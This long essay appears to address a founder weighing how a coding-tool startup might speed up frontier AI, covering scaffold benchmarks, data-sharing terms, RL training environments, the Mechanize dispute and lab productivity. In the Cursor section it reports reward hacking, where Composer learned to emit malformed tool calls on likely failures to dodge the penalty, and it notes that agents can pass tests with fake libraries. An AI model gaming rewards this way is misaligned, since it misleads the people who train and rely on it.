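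There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, and 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%, though one model, Inkling, lost up to 7.5 points in the wrong scaffold. The other two models solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise their scores.

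Scaffolds matter more when a model has little context to work with. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context, which is very little for a coding task. A scaffold that shortened old results and stepped in when the model stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. A product that runs small, cheap models could gain a lot from this kind of scaffold, but the gain helps those models catch up and does little for the most capable ones, which have far more context.

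### Commercial scaffolds on longer tasks

SWE-bench tasks are fairly short, so they might miss what commercial scaffolds are good at. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tests models on longer tasks. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial scaffolds with METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct has the model act, look at the result and repeat. Triframe has several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals.

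With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the results, or about half. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference wasn't significant. METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens to perform well and raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed.

The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent gain in real-world usefulness came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It also claims that METR's chart misses this gain because METR doesn't test models inside those products, but a reply to the essay points out that METR had tested both. The essay may still be right about usefulness, because METR's agents work alone, whereas people who use Claude Code usually check its work and redirect it as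 they go. A scaffold could make that collaboration far better without helping a model finish a longer task by itself. This would be a good kind of improvement for a founder worried about the race to sell, although engineers at the AI labs would benefit from it too.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

One result from 2026 seems to show a huge overhang. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Those two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. When effort was held constant, changing the scaffold raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort, and from 54.8% to 99.9% one step below "extra high".

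The lower scores come from ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. With it, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI had already examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

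Both features are settings in OpenAI's ordinary developer service, and the company already used them in ChatGPT and Codex. Most of its customers therefore already had the benefit of them. Astra's two scores show that a scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, but they give little reason to think that a founder could add 37 points to a product that already uses the recommended settings.

They show why people who test models for danger need a good scaffold. An evaluator using the standard one would have badly underestimated Astra. The developer in the 2024 forum discussion had heard this given as a reason to build better scaffolds. But a new product helps with testing only if it gets better performance from a model than the laboratory's own tools do, which METR's comparison suggests is uncommon.

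### Savings in cost

Scaffolds still differ enormously in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by no more than 8 points, but the least efficient scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens.

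Gundlach and colleagues found even larger differences in public results for 18 models. In some cases, switching from one general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They compare this with two years of ordinary progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold each year. In their data, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did.

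This contradicts Liu and Han less than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues compared most scaffolds with a single baseline, so a weak baseline would make the others look good. They warn that some of the specialised scaffolds may be fitted too closely to the tests. They also considered price, while the studies that found small differences mostly measured only whether an agent solved the task.

Agents that use fewer tokens can also speed up the race, because a lab could run more of them on the same machines. But they reduce what the product's maker pays the model supplier for each task. Dan and colleagues found that the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi. A change like that would halve the supplier's income from the product if customers gave it the same amount of work, though they might well give it more.

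### Are scaffolds most of the remaining gap?

The forum participant who refused to build these tools imagined a model at the level of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with a perfect scaffold. The model could bring any information on a computer into its context, use any function a person could use, and store and retrieve its own knowledge, and it would have been trained to do all of this. The participant thought such a system might already be able to improve itself slowly, though perhaps at a prohibitive cost, and that the scaffold would be hard to build.

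The developer replied that a command line with administrator rights already provided most of that list. They said the scaffold they had in mind wouldn't train the model or supply the machine-learning research skill that self-improvement requires. The other participant doubted that much skill was necessary, since a model that could read papers and do routine work might run many useful experiments that nobody had got round to. The developer answered that many people were watching for self-improvement, and that it evidently took more than connecting a model to a command line.

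The evidence on tools supports the developer. A scaffold with only a command line does about as well as Claude Code on the benchmarks above, and strong models now write many of the tools they lack. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, the model built tools for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols.

Training, the refuser's last condition, has turned out to matter far more than the others. Labs have trained models to use tools over long tasks, and those models are much closer to autonomous agents than o1 was. A founder who pays for access to a model doesn't supply that training, but a company that builds RL environments can.

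None of these experiments put a model as weak as o1 into a 2026 scaffold, so they don't show how much ability models had in 2024 that the scaffolds of the time failed to bring out. They also provide little evidence about scaffolds that coordinate many agents, like the thousands that Cursor used to work on a web browser. If a large overhang remains, it is more likely to be in coordinating many agents than in another way of searching files.

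### Putting a size on one idea

Suppose a founder finds a better way for agents to remember long tasks, and every leading laboratory copies it. Suppose also that the method makes the laboratories' coding agents 1% more productive, that a tenth of the speed of AI research depends on those agents, and that the laboratories would have found the method themselves 60 days later. Research then runs 0.1% faster for 60 days, which puts it 0.06 days, or about 86 minutes, ahead of where it would have been.

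The better agents are a temporary gain, because the laboratories would have had them after 60 days anyway. The extra research done in the meantime lasts. The clawback shouldn't reduce that research much, since it is spread across the field rather than confined to scaffolds.

All three inputs are guesses, and 1% may be too high for a single feature, since a year of work on Claude Code seems to have changed little. Still, 86 minutes is about 17 times the shift from the product's $2 million in payments. An idea that made agents 10% more productive would put research ahead by more than 14 hours. An idea doesn't speed up research this way if no laboratory learns about it or if it only helps with invoices.

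### Publishing a scaffold or keeping it private

A founder has some control over whether labs learn the idea. ARC Evals, which later became METR, faced a similar choice in 2023 when it published a study of whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks on their own. It left out the complete records of what its agents did and the detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses.

The group held back some material even though its best guess was that publishing more would have lowered the overall risk and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. It chose caution because some reviewers of a draft had serious concerns, there had been little public debate, and its own analysis was at an early stage. It let safety researchers request more and planned to share some of the unpublished material with laboratories and policymakers.

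The concern had some basis, since the creator of Auto-GPT, an early agent that many people copied, said that a description of ARC Evals' earlier work had inspired him. ARC Evals thought that something similar would have appeared soon anyway, and noted that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, was developed independently and released before ARC Evals' work was public.

Christiano favoured sharing more information about what AI systems can and can't do. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up progress, partly because people outside the field learn the most from it. He was willing to include small details of agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

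A founder can usually publish how often a commercial scaffold succeeds, what it costs and where it fails, while keeping the code and methods private. Those results would give outsiders most of the benefit Christiano describes. Competitors would also learn from them that such a scaffold works, which is sometimes enough of a hint to help them build their own.

ARC Evals' compromise doesn't fully fit this founder's situation, because it withheld details from the public but planned to share some with the laboratories, which are the ones the founder is worried about. Secrecy also matters less now that anyone can download a scaffold that performs about as well as Claude Code. Publishing another file-search tool or slightly better instructions for writing tests would change very little. A new method for coordinating hundreds of agents, or for keeping one on task for a week, is worth holding back.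 This loses the founder little, since most companies would keep such a method from their competitors anyway.

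## Data and training tasks that reach the laboratories

A laboratory can copy an idea about scaffolds from a short description, but to train on data it needs the records themselves, and whether it may use them usually depends on contracts and account settings. A coding company can contribute to model training in three ways: its model supplier may train on users' sessions, the company may train its own model on customers' reactions, or it may build training tasks and sell them to laboratories. A company with an ordinary coding product can fairly easily keep sessions and reactions from the laboratories, but one that sells them training tasks can't avoid helping them improve their models, because that is what they are paying for.

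### User sessions kept by the supplier

The laboratory that supplies the model sees each request, the code sent with it, the model's replies, the test results and any complaint that a fix broke something else. It could train its next model to imitate the sessions that ended well. It could also build exercises from the tasks on which the current model failed.

Whether it may do so depends mostly on the type of account. By late 2025 the three suppliers had similar rules:

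| Supplier | Paid developer and business access | Consumer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training unless the customer agrees | Each user chooses, and the choice covers Claude Code on a personal plan |
| OpenAI | No training unless the customer agrees | Training unless the user turns it off |
| Google | No training on paid use of the Gemini developer service, but Google may use free traffic | Training unless the user turns off saved activity |

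These rules change, so a founder should read the current terms when signing and again at each renewal. Until August 2025, for example, Anthropic didn't normally train on consumers' conversations. It then asked them to choose whether to allow it, in a notice with the switch already set to allow, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed.

A company that sells a coding product normally pays for developer access, so by default its users' sessions don't train the supplier's models. There are a few exceptions. A founder who builds a prototype on Google's free tier shares the prototype's traffic with Google. If a product lets customers sign in with their own consumer accounts, each customer's setting applies instead of the company's contract. If someone reports a bad answer to the supplier and attaches the conversation, that report may also become training data. OpenAI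 has offered some developers free usage in return for sharing their traffic, which a young company short of cash may find hard to refuse.

Most products would add little to the laboratories' data, because the laboratories run their own coding tools and see far more sessions than a small company could send them. A product for an unusual kind of work, such as programming factory machines, would add more, because a laboratory sees few examples of that work elsewhere.

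### Feedback that trains the company's own model

Cursor has trained models on its customers' reactions without sharing them with a laboratory. Its Tab feature predicts the user's next edit, and the user either accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing. In September 2025 Cursor said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that the company used users' responses for reinforcement learning.

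In Cursor's example, Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

A suggestion's expected score is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training pushes the model to withhold suggestions that users are unlikely to accept. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough user responses for the next round of training in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

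Composer, Cursor's own agent model, carries out whole tasks. Cursor trained the first version, released in October 2025, in simulated projects with the same tools the product uses. In March 2026 the company described also training Composer on live use, based on whether users kept an edit or complained about it, and releasing new versions as often as every five hours. Because Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained a malformed tool call, the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a malformed call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures.

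Customers can stop this use of their work by turning on Cursor's privacy mode, under which Cursor promises that neither it nor its suppliers will train on their code. Suppliers also restrict it. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid their own customers to use their models' output to build competing models, so a company that shows users Claude's suggestions can't assume that it may train a competing model on the ones they accept. Users' reactions to the company's own model are safer to train on.

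The effect on the frontier race depends on what the company trains. A model that predicts the next few lines, or decides which files to open, is useless for almost anything else. It may also slow the race slightly, because the company doesn't pay a frontier laboratory for the requests it handles. But an agent trained to finish long programming tasks is dual-use, and a company that keeps improving one is becoming a competitor in the race, though a smaller one than the laboratories. The company also holds feedback that a future owner could use.

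### How an RL environment works

Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern* lists the parts of an RL task as a prompt, an environment to work in and an automatic grader. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate* describes environments that simulate offices, with email, chat, a code editor and a browser. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Mechanize's founders, compared building them to making "a very boring video game".

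Mechanize published one worked example in May 2026, a programming task called GBA Eval. It runs like this:

1. The prompt asks the agent to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that lets a computer run games made for Nintendo's old handheld console. The agent has to start from nothing and use the programming language Rust.
2. The agent writes code, runs it and corrects it. It has 24 hours, according to iFeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).
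3. The grader compares the finished program with Mesen2, an existing emulator. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, explains that some tests press a fixed series of buttons and compare the video frames that follow. Others check the sound. The grader combines the results into one score.
4. In training, the laboratory uses the score as a reward.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and scores 20, 40, 40 and 80 out of 100, for an average of 45. In one common method, the laboratory adjusts the model to make the steps in the attempt that scored 80 more likely and the steps in the attempt that scored 20 less likely. It repeats this over a great many attempts and tasks.

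GBA Eval is a public test, not one of the environments Mechanize sells. Mechanize's *Introducing GBA Eval* presents it as an example of careful grading for a single long task. A laboratory would use the grade from a task it bought in the same way.

If all four attempts had scored zero, the laboratory would have had nothing to reinforce. That is why Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expect training to start with examples from human professionals, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from reward. Four perfect scores would be just as useless for training, so laboratories have to keep buying or building harder environments as models improve.

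Grading takes the most work. Checking whether code passes a thorough set of existing tests is easy, as Erdil and colleagues point out, but it is much harder to judge whether other people will be able to maintain the code, or whether an agent understood a customer who didn't quite know what they wanted. A poorly designed grader can also reward the wrong thing, as when an agent passes its tests with a fake software library. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* relays a report that one Mechanize engineer takes about a week to build a task, and spends most of that effort making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. If 20 of the company's 35 or so people each finished one task a week, it would produce about 1,000 a year.

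Selling well-made training environments may have a safety benefit. A model that earns rewards by cheating learns to cheat, so a laboratory that trains with well-made graders might end up with a more honest model than one that trains with sloppy ones. But the same environments also make the model more capable, and the seller cannot control how the laboratory uses that improvement.

### Who buys environments

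Mechanize describes its customers as "the leading AI labs", without naming them. It doesn't train models and has no plans for a consumer product. Laboratories also build their own environments, and several other companies sell them. The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that annualised revenue at Fleet, a startup, had grown from $1 million late in one year to more than $60 million the next. Fortune (2026) covered a $43 million investment in Deeptune, whose backers included an OpenAI researcher and the head of Mercor, another AI company. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor bought Deeptune four months later.

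Deeptune's environments imitate the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and engineers who keep software running. Mechanize began with software engineering alone, but its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the wages paid worldwide at around $60 trillion a year, called the market "absurdly large" and wrote that they wanted to bring about the abundance resulting from such automation as soon as possible.

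Mechanize's founders wrote that a shortage of realistic environments would soon hold back reinforcement learning. They said their immediate goal was to end that shortage and speed up progress towards a fully automated economy, whereas most founders of coding products would regard a faster race as a side effect.

### The dispute over Mechanize

The launch on April 17, 2025 caused an argument, largely because all three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies how fast AI is progressing. Besiroglu had co-founded it. Epoch had taken money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and had sought donations and staff among people worried about AI risk.

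Critics thought the company would make dangerous systems arrive sooner and that its founders should have known better. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*). Another critic took the launch as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on frontier capabilities. Others asked why the founders were confident enough to act when a mistake could do so much harm, and wanted them to explain in detail why they thought the risk was low.

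Defenders answered that nobody had changed sides. Mechanize's founders, especially Barnett, had argued publicly for years against the standard case that AI might escape human control. They expected AI to make people much richer and thought delay would itself do great harm, so starting the company was consistent with their beliefs. A critic replied, correctly, that this didn't make the company any less harmful, but the consistency does count against the charge of betrayal. An Anthropic employee made the related point that Anthropic's founders had said they were starting a company to make AI go well, while Mechanize's founders hardly claimed an altruistic motive.

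The founders also expected the change to be slow. The Decoder reported that Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years to train agents for any job done at a computer, while Besiroglu and Erdil thought it could take 20 to 30. If they are right, society has more time to adapt than most of their critics assume. Barnett argued that greater total wealth would outweigh the harm from lost jobs, though The Decoder found no concrete plan for helping the people who lost them.

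One investor in Mechanize defended the company on different grounds. He wasn't much worried about AI that does economically useful work, and was far more worried about the "geniuses in a data center" that the heads of the leading laboratories seemed to want, meaning many AI systems that outthink human experts. Barnett had drawn the same contrast when he announced the company, betting that most of AI's value would come from broad automation. A critic replied that nobody could automate the whole economy cheaply without also helping others build superhuman AI researchers. Another pointed out that better RL environments would also help build the "geniuses".

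The critics' argument is stronger. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, and Mechanize chose to automate it first, for customers who build frontier models. The investor's distinction would apply better to a company that sold only accounting tasks, but the founders' own theory weakens it even in that case. Erdil and colleagues argue that models trained in rich and varied environments will stop overfitting to narrow tasks and develop more general abilities as agents. If that is true, practice at accounting also helps a model do research. Someone who thinks AI poses little risk could accept all this and still support the company.

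### What the founders owed to earlier donors

The argument about donors doesn't depend on who is right about AI risk. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to fund its work until September 2025. Some donors may have given because they wanted AI to be safer, and Epoch may have spent part of their money after several of its leading people stopped sharing that concern.

One commenter asked whether a donor would have funded Epoch so many years in advance if they had known how its views would change. If not, Epoch might have a duty to return the unspent money or pass it to someone else. The commenter compared the situation to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre and keeps spending progressives' donations, but acknowledged that Epoch's shift was less pronounced. Another critic asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

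The case on the other side is fairly strong. Donors had paid for research on AI progress, and Epoch had delivered it. People on both sides of the debate about risk used its work. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch and stayed there, said that he had started it to learn more about AI and its risks. He said he had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned, and had tried to be open about the change. He favoured faster development, partly so that his older relatives would live to benefit, but stressed that his colleagues' views varied. None of the critics pointed to a promise that he or the three founders had broken.

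Without such a promise, it is hard to say that the founders owed anyone repayment. Donors still had a reasonable complaint if Epoch's appeals had led them to assume a shared purpose. People who start a coding company after working for a safety charity can avoid much of this trouble if they tell funders when their own views change and pay for any data or tests they take.

### Google hires the team

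Another defence of Mechanize, that it might never become important, was harder to make in 2026 than in 2025. In April 2026 the company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. In August, Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of the staff and receive a non-exclusive licence to the technology, while Mechanize would keep its ownership and remain a separate company.

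Google's deal with Mechanize had closed by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, reportedly with more than a dozen engineers. They were working mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's general training on text and its final training on tasks. Mechanize carried on under a new chief executive. Sina gives no final price.

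At $1.5 billion, Google would have paid about $43 million for each of Mechanize's 35 or so employees, including those who stayed behind. The Next Web warns that the figure covers the whole arrangement and could include licence fees, salaries and payments to investors. Google may also have paid extra because its models had fallen behind in coding. The price shows that a leading laboratory badly wanted these people, but it doesn't show how much Mechanize's environments had improved anyone's models.

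The deal may slow the race by depriving other laboratories of some skilled environment builders, who now work only for Google. But it may also speed the race up, because Google could catch up in coding and give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to hurry. Mechanize's largest contribution may turn out to be the team it assembled, which a laboratory could hire outright, rather than the products critics worried about in 2025.

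### What selling environments adds, and how to limit it

Suppose better environments account for a fifth of frontier models' yearly progress in coding, and one seller supplies 5% of the useful environments. That seller is then responsible for 1% of a year's progress, or about 3.7 days. If other sellers or the laboratories themselves would have supplied half of that anyway, the seller's added contribution is about 1.8 days.

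These inputs are guesses, and the 5% share would suit a successful specialist, not a new company. On the same assumptions, a seller with 0.1% of the market would bring progress forward by about 53 minutes, still more than ten times the five-minute shift from the coding product's $2 million in payments. A seller that keeps its share adds another 53 minutes every year.

A coding company can end up selling training environments to laboratories without having planned to. It already has real tasks, working codebases and tests that show whether a fix succeeded, which is most of what an environment needs. A laboratory may offer more for a few hundred environments than the company earns from subscriptions in a year. The customers' contracts might forbid the sale, but a founder worried about the race should rule it out in advance either way.

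One compromise is to sell tasks only for testing. Laboratories use Mechanize's environments both to train models and to evaluate them, and evaluation can show that a model has become dangerous. A clause that forbids training is hard to enforce once the laboratory has the grader on its own machines, so the seller can instead run the grader as a service and limit each laboratory's attempts. A test needs perhaps a few dozen attempts at each task, while reinforcement learning usually needs far more, so a low limit makes the grader nearly useless for training. The laboratory could still study the failures and build similar tasks, but it would have to do that work itself.

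## Customers who use the tool to build AI

A coding company can speed up the AI laboratories' work by selling them its product, even if it keeps its data and best ideas from them. Most business software doesn't raise this problem, but the people who build frontier models write a lot of code, so a tool that helps programmers in general can also speed up AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI models. Oliver Habryka makes an exception for speeding up AI R&D in his defence of startups.

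### Why research speeds up less than coding

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days of work to improve a model, and coding takes up 30 of them. A tool that doubles the speed of coding cuts those 30 days to 15. The whole job then takes 85 days, so it goes about 18% faster (100 ÷ 85 = 1.18). The other 70 days go on waiting for experiments, working out what the results mean and choosing what to try next, and the tool shortens none of that. The general formula is:

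**overall speed = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ k)**

Here c is coding's share of the work and k is how many times faster coding becomes.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% faster overall | 8% | 11% |
| 30% | 18% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 100% |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that aren't sped up.

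This changes which products matter most. If a laboratory already codes four times as fast, the 30 days of coding in a 100-day job have shrunk to 7.5, and the job takes 77.5 days. Doubling coding speed again would make the job only 5% faster. If 10 of the other 70 days are spent reviewing code, a product that halved review time would make the job 7% faster. A code reviewer could therefore speed up a laboratory's research more than an agent would, even though it looks like a more cautious product to sell and may catch faults that matter for safety.

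Better code can also make experiments run faster, but the formula assumes that faster coding leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Gains like Mythos Preview's are unlikely in a laboratory's main training code, which its engineers have already worked hard to speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program already running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

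Faster coding may also run into a shortage of computing power, because people who finish their code sooner want to run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. People who agree on how much a coding tool speeds up a programmer can therefore still disagree widely about how much it speeds up a laboratory.

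### Do coding tools make programmers faster?

Early tools that suggested the next few lines of code seemed to help developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers such a tool. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was noisy.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, stricter test by METR of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed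 it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The result is weak evidence about the tools of 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) ran a second study, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the change. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks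 for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing people and tasks, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

Self-reports are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

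### More code, but fewer extra releases

Larger studies of ordinary work find bigger gains, at least in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when engineers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

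Not all of that came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of co-workers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They call this strong evidence of a gain but weaker evidence of its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Under two stricter methods, the average effect of starting to use AI fell from 42% to between 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual standard. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

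Because of the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers reversed more changes than before, but not a larger share of them. The customer's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so a productive customer can also send much more money to a laboratory.

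In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar users from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, from line completion to autonomous agents, saved 180% more batches of changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

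Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. That is very low, meaning that one can't easily replace the other. Suppose, for example, that code and human effort start out equally important at one stage. In economists' standard formula for this, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Each later stage shrinks the gain further.

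These results probably understate what laboratories gain. Their engineers get the newest models early. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so most of its code is new. A laboratory can also learn from an experiment without winning customers for it, so the weak demand for new apps doesn't limit its gains.

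### What Anthropic reports about itself

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and results from Demirer and colleagues suggest the overstatement could be large. Among the developers they studied, interactive agents like Claude Code also increased lines of code more than eightfold, but increased releases by only 20%.

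Anthropic also asked 130 employees on its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median estimate was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial suggests it could be much lower.

Agents may also speed up the parts of research that the 18% example left unchanged. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But if agents can design and run experiments, a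 good coding agent speeds up more of the research than just writing code.

Anthropic has since begun publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at the second-highest level, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at any one time.

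The index measures who does the work, so its rise to 26% doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster. Outsiders also can't check the figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that information about AI's part in AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Could the speed-up feed itself?

If better models speed up research enough, progress could keep accelerating even if laboratories hired no one and bought no more machines. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large this speedup would have to be, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a 1% gain in training efficiency raised the score by about 0.065 points. For progress to keep accelerating, each 0.065-point increase would have to make research at least 1% more productive, or about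 15% for each full point.

They then compare that with a generous estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If AI had made research 4 times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. If only coding had become 4 times as fast, and coding was 30% of the work, research would have gone 29% faster and each point would have added 1.6%.

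Both numbers are below 15%, but they are averages over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this report, don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself. If it does, a product that puts research an hour ahead would still gain only an hour, but models would improve much more in that hour.

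### What an outside tool adds at a laboratory

AI laboratories have little reason to buy someone else's coding tool when they have their own. If a laboratory used an editor running on a rival's model, it would be sending the rival its training code. Its own tool is also cheap to run and works with unreleased models. Even ordinary companies are switching. The company that He and colleagues studied started with Cursor, added Claude Code around June 2025 and dropped Cursor in February 2026.

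The figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish are about their own models, so it is hard to tell how much lab staff still use outside tools. Anthropic's account of its history goes straight from people pasting chatbot answers into text editors to its own agents.

Other AI developers have more use for an outside product. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Its methods detected AI in none of the pull requests from early 2024 and in 17% of those from the end of the study period. The true share must be higher, since many developers leave no trace of the tools they use. Some of this code probably helps the leading laboratories too, because anyone can use an open-source library.

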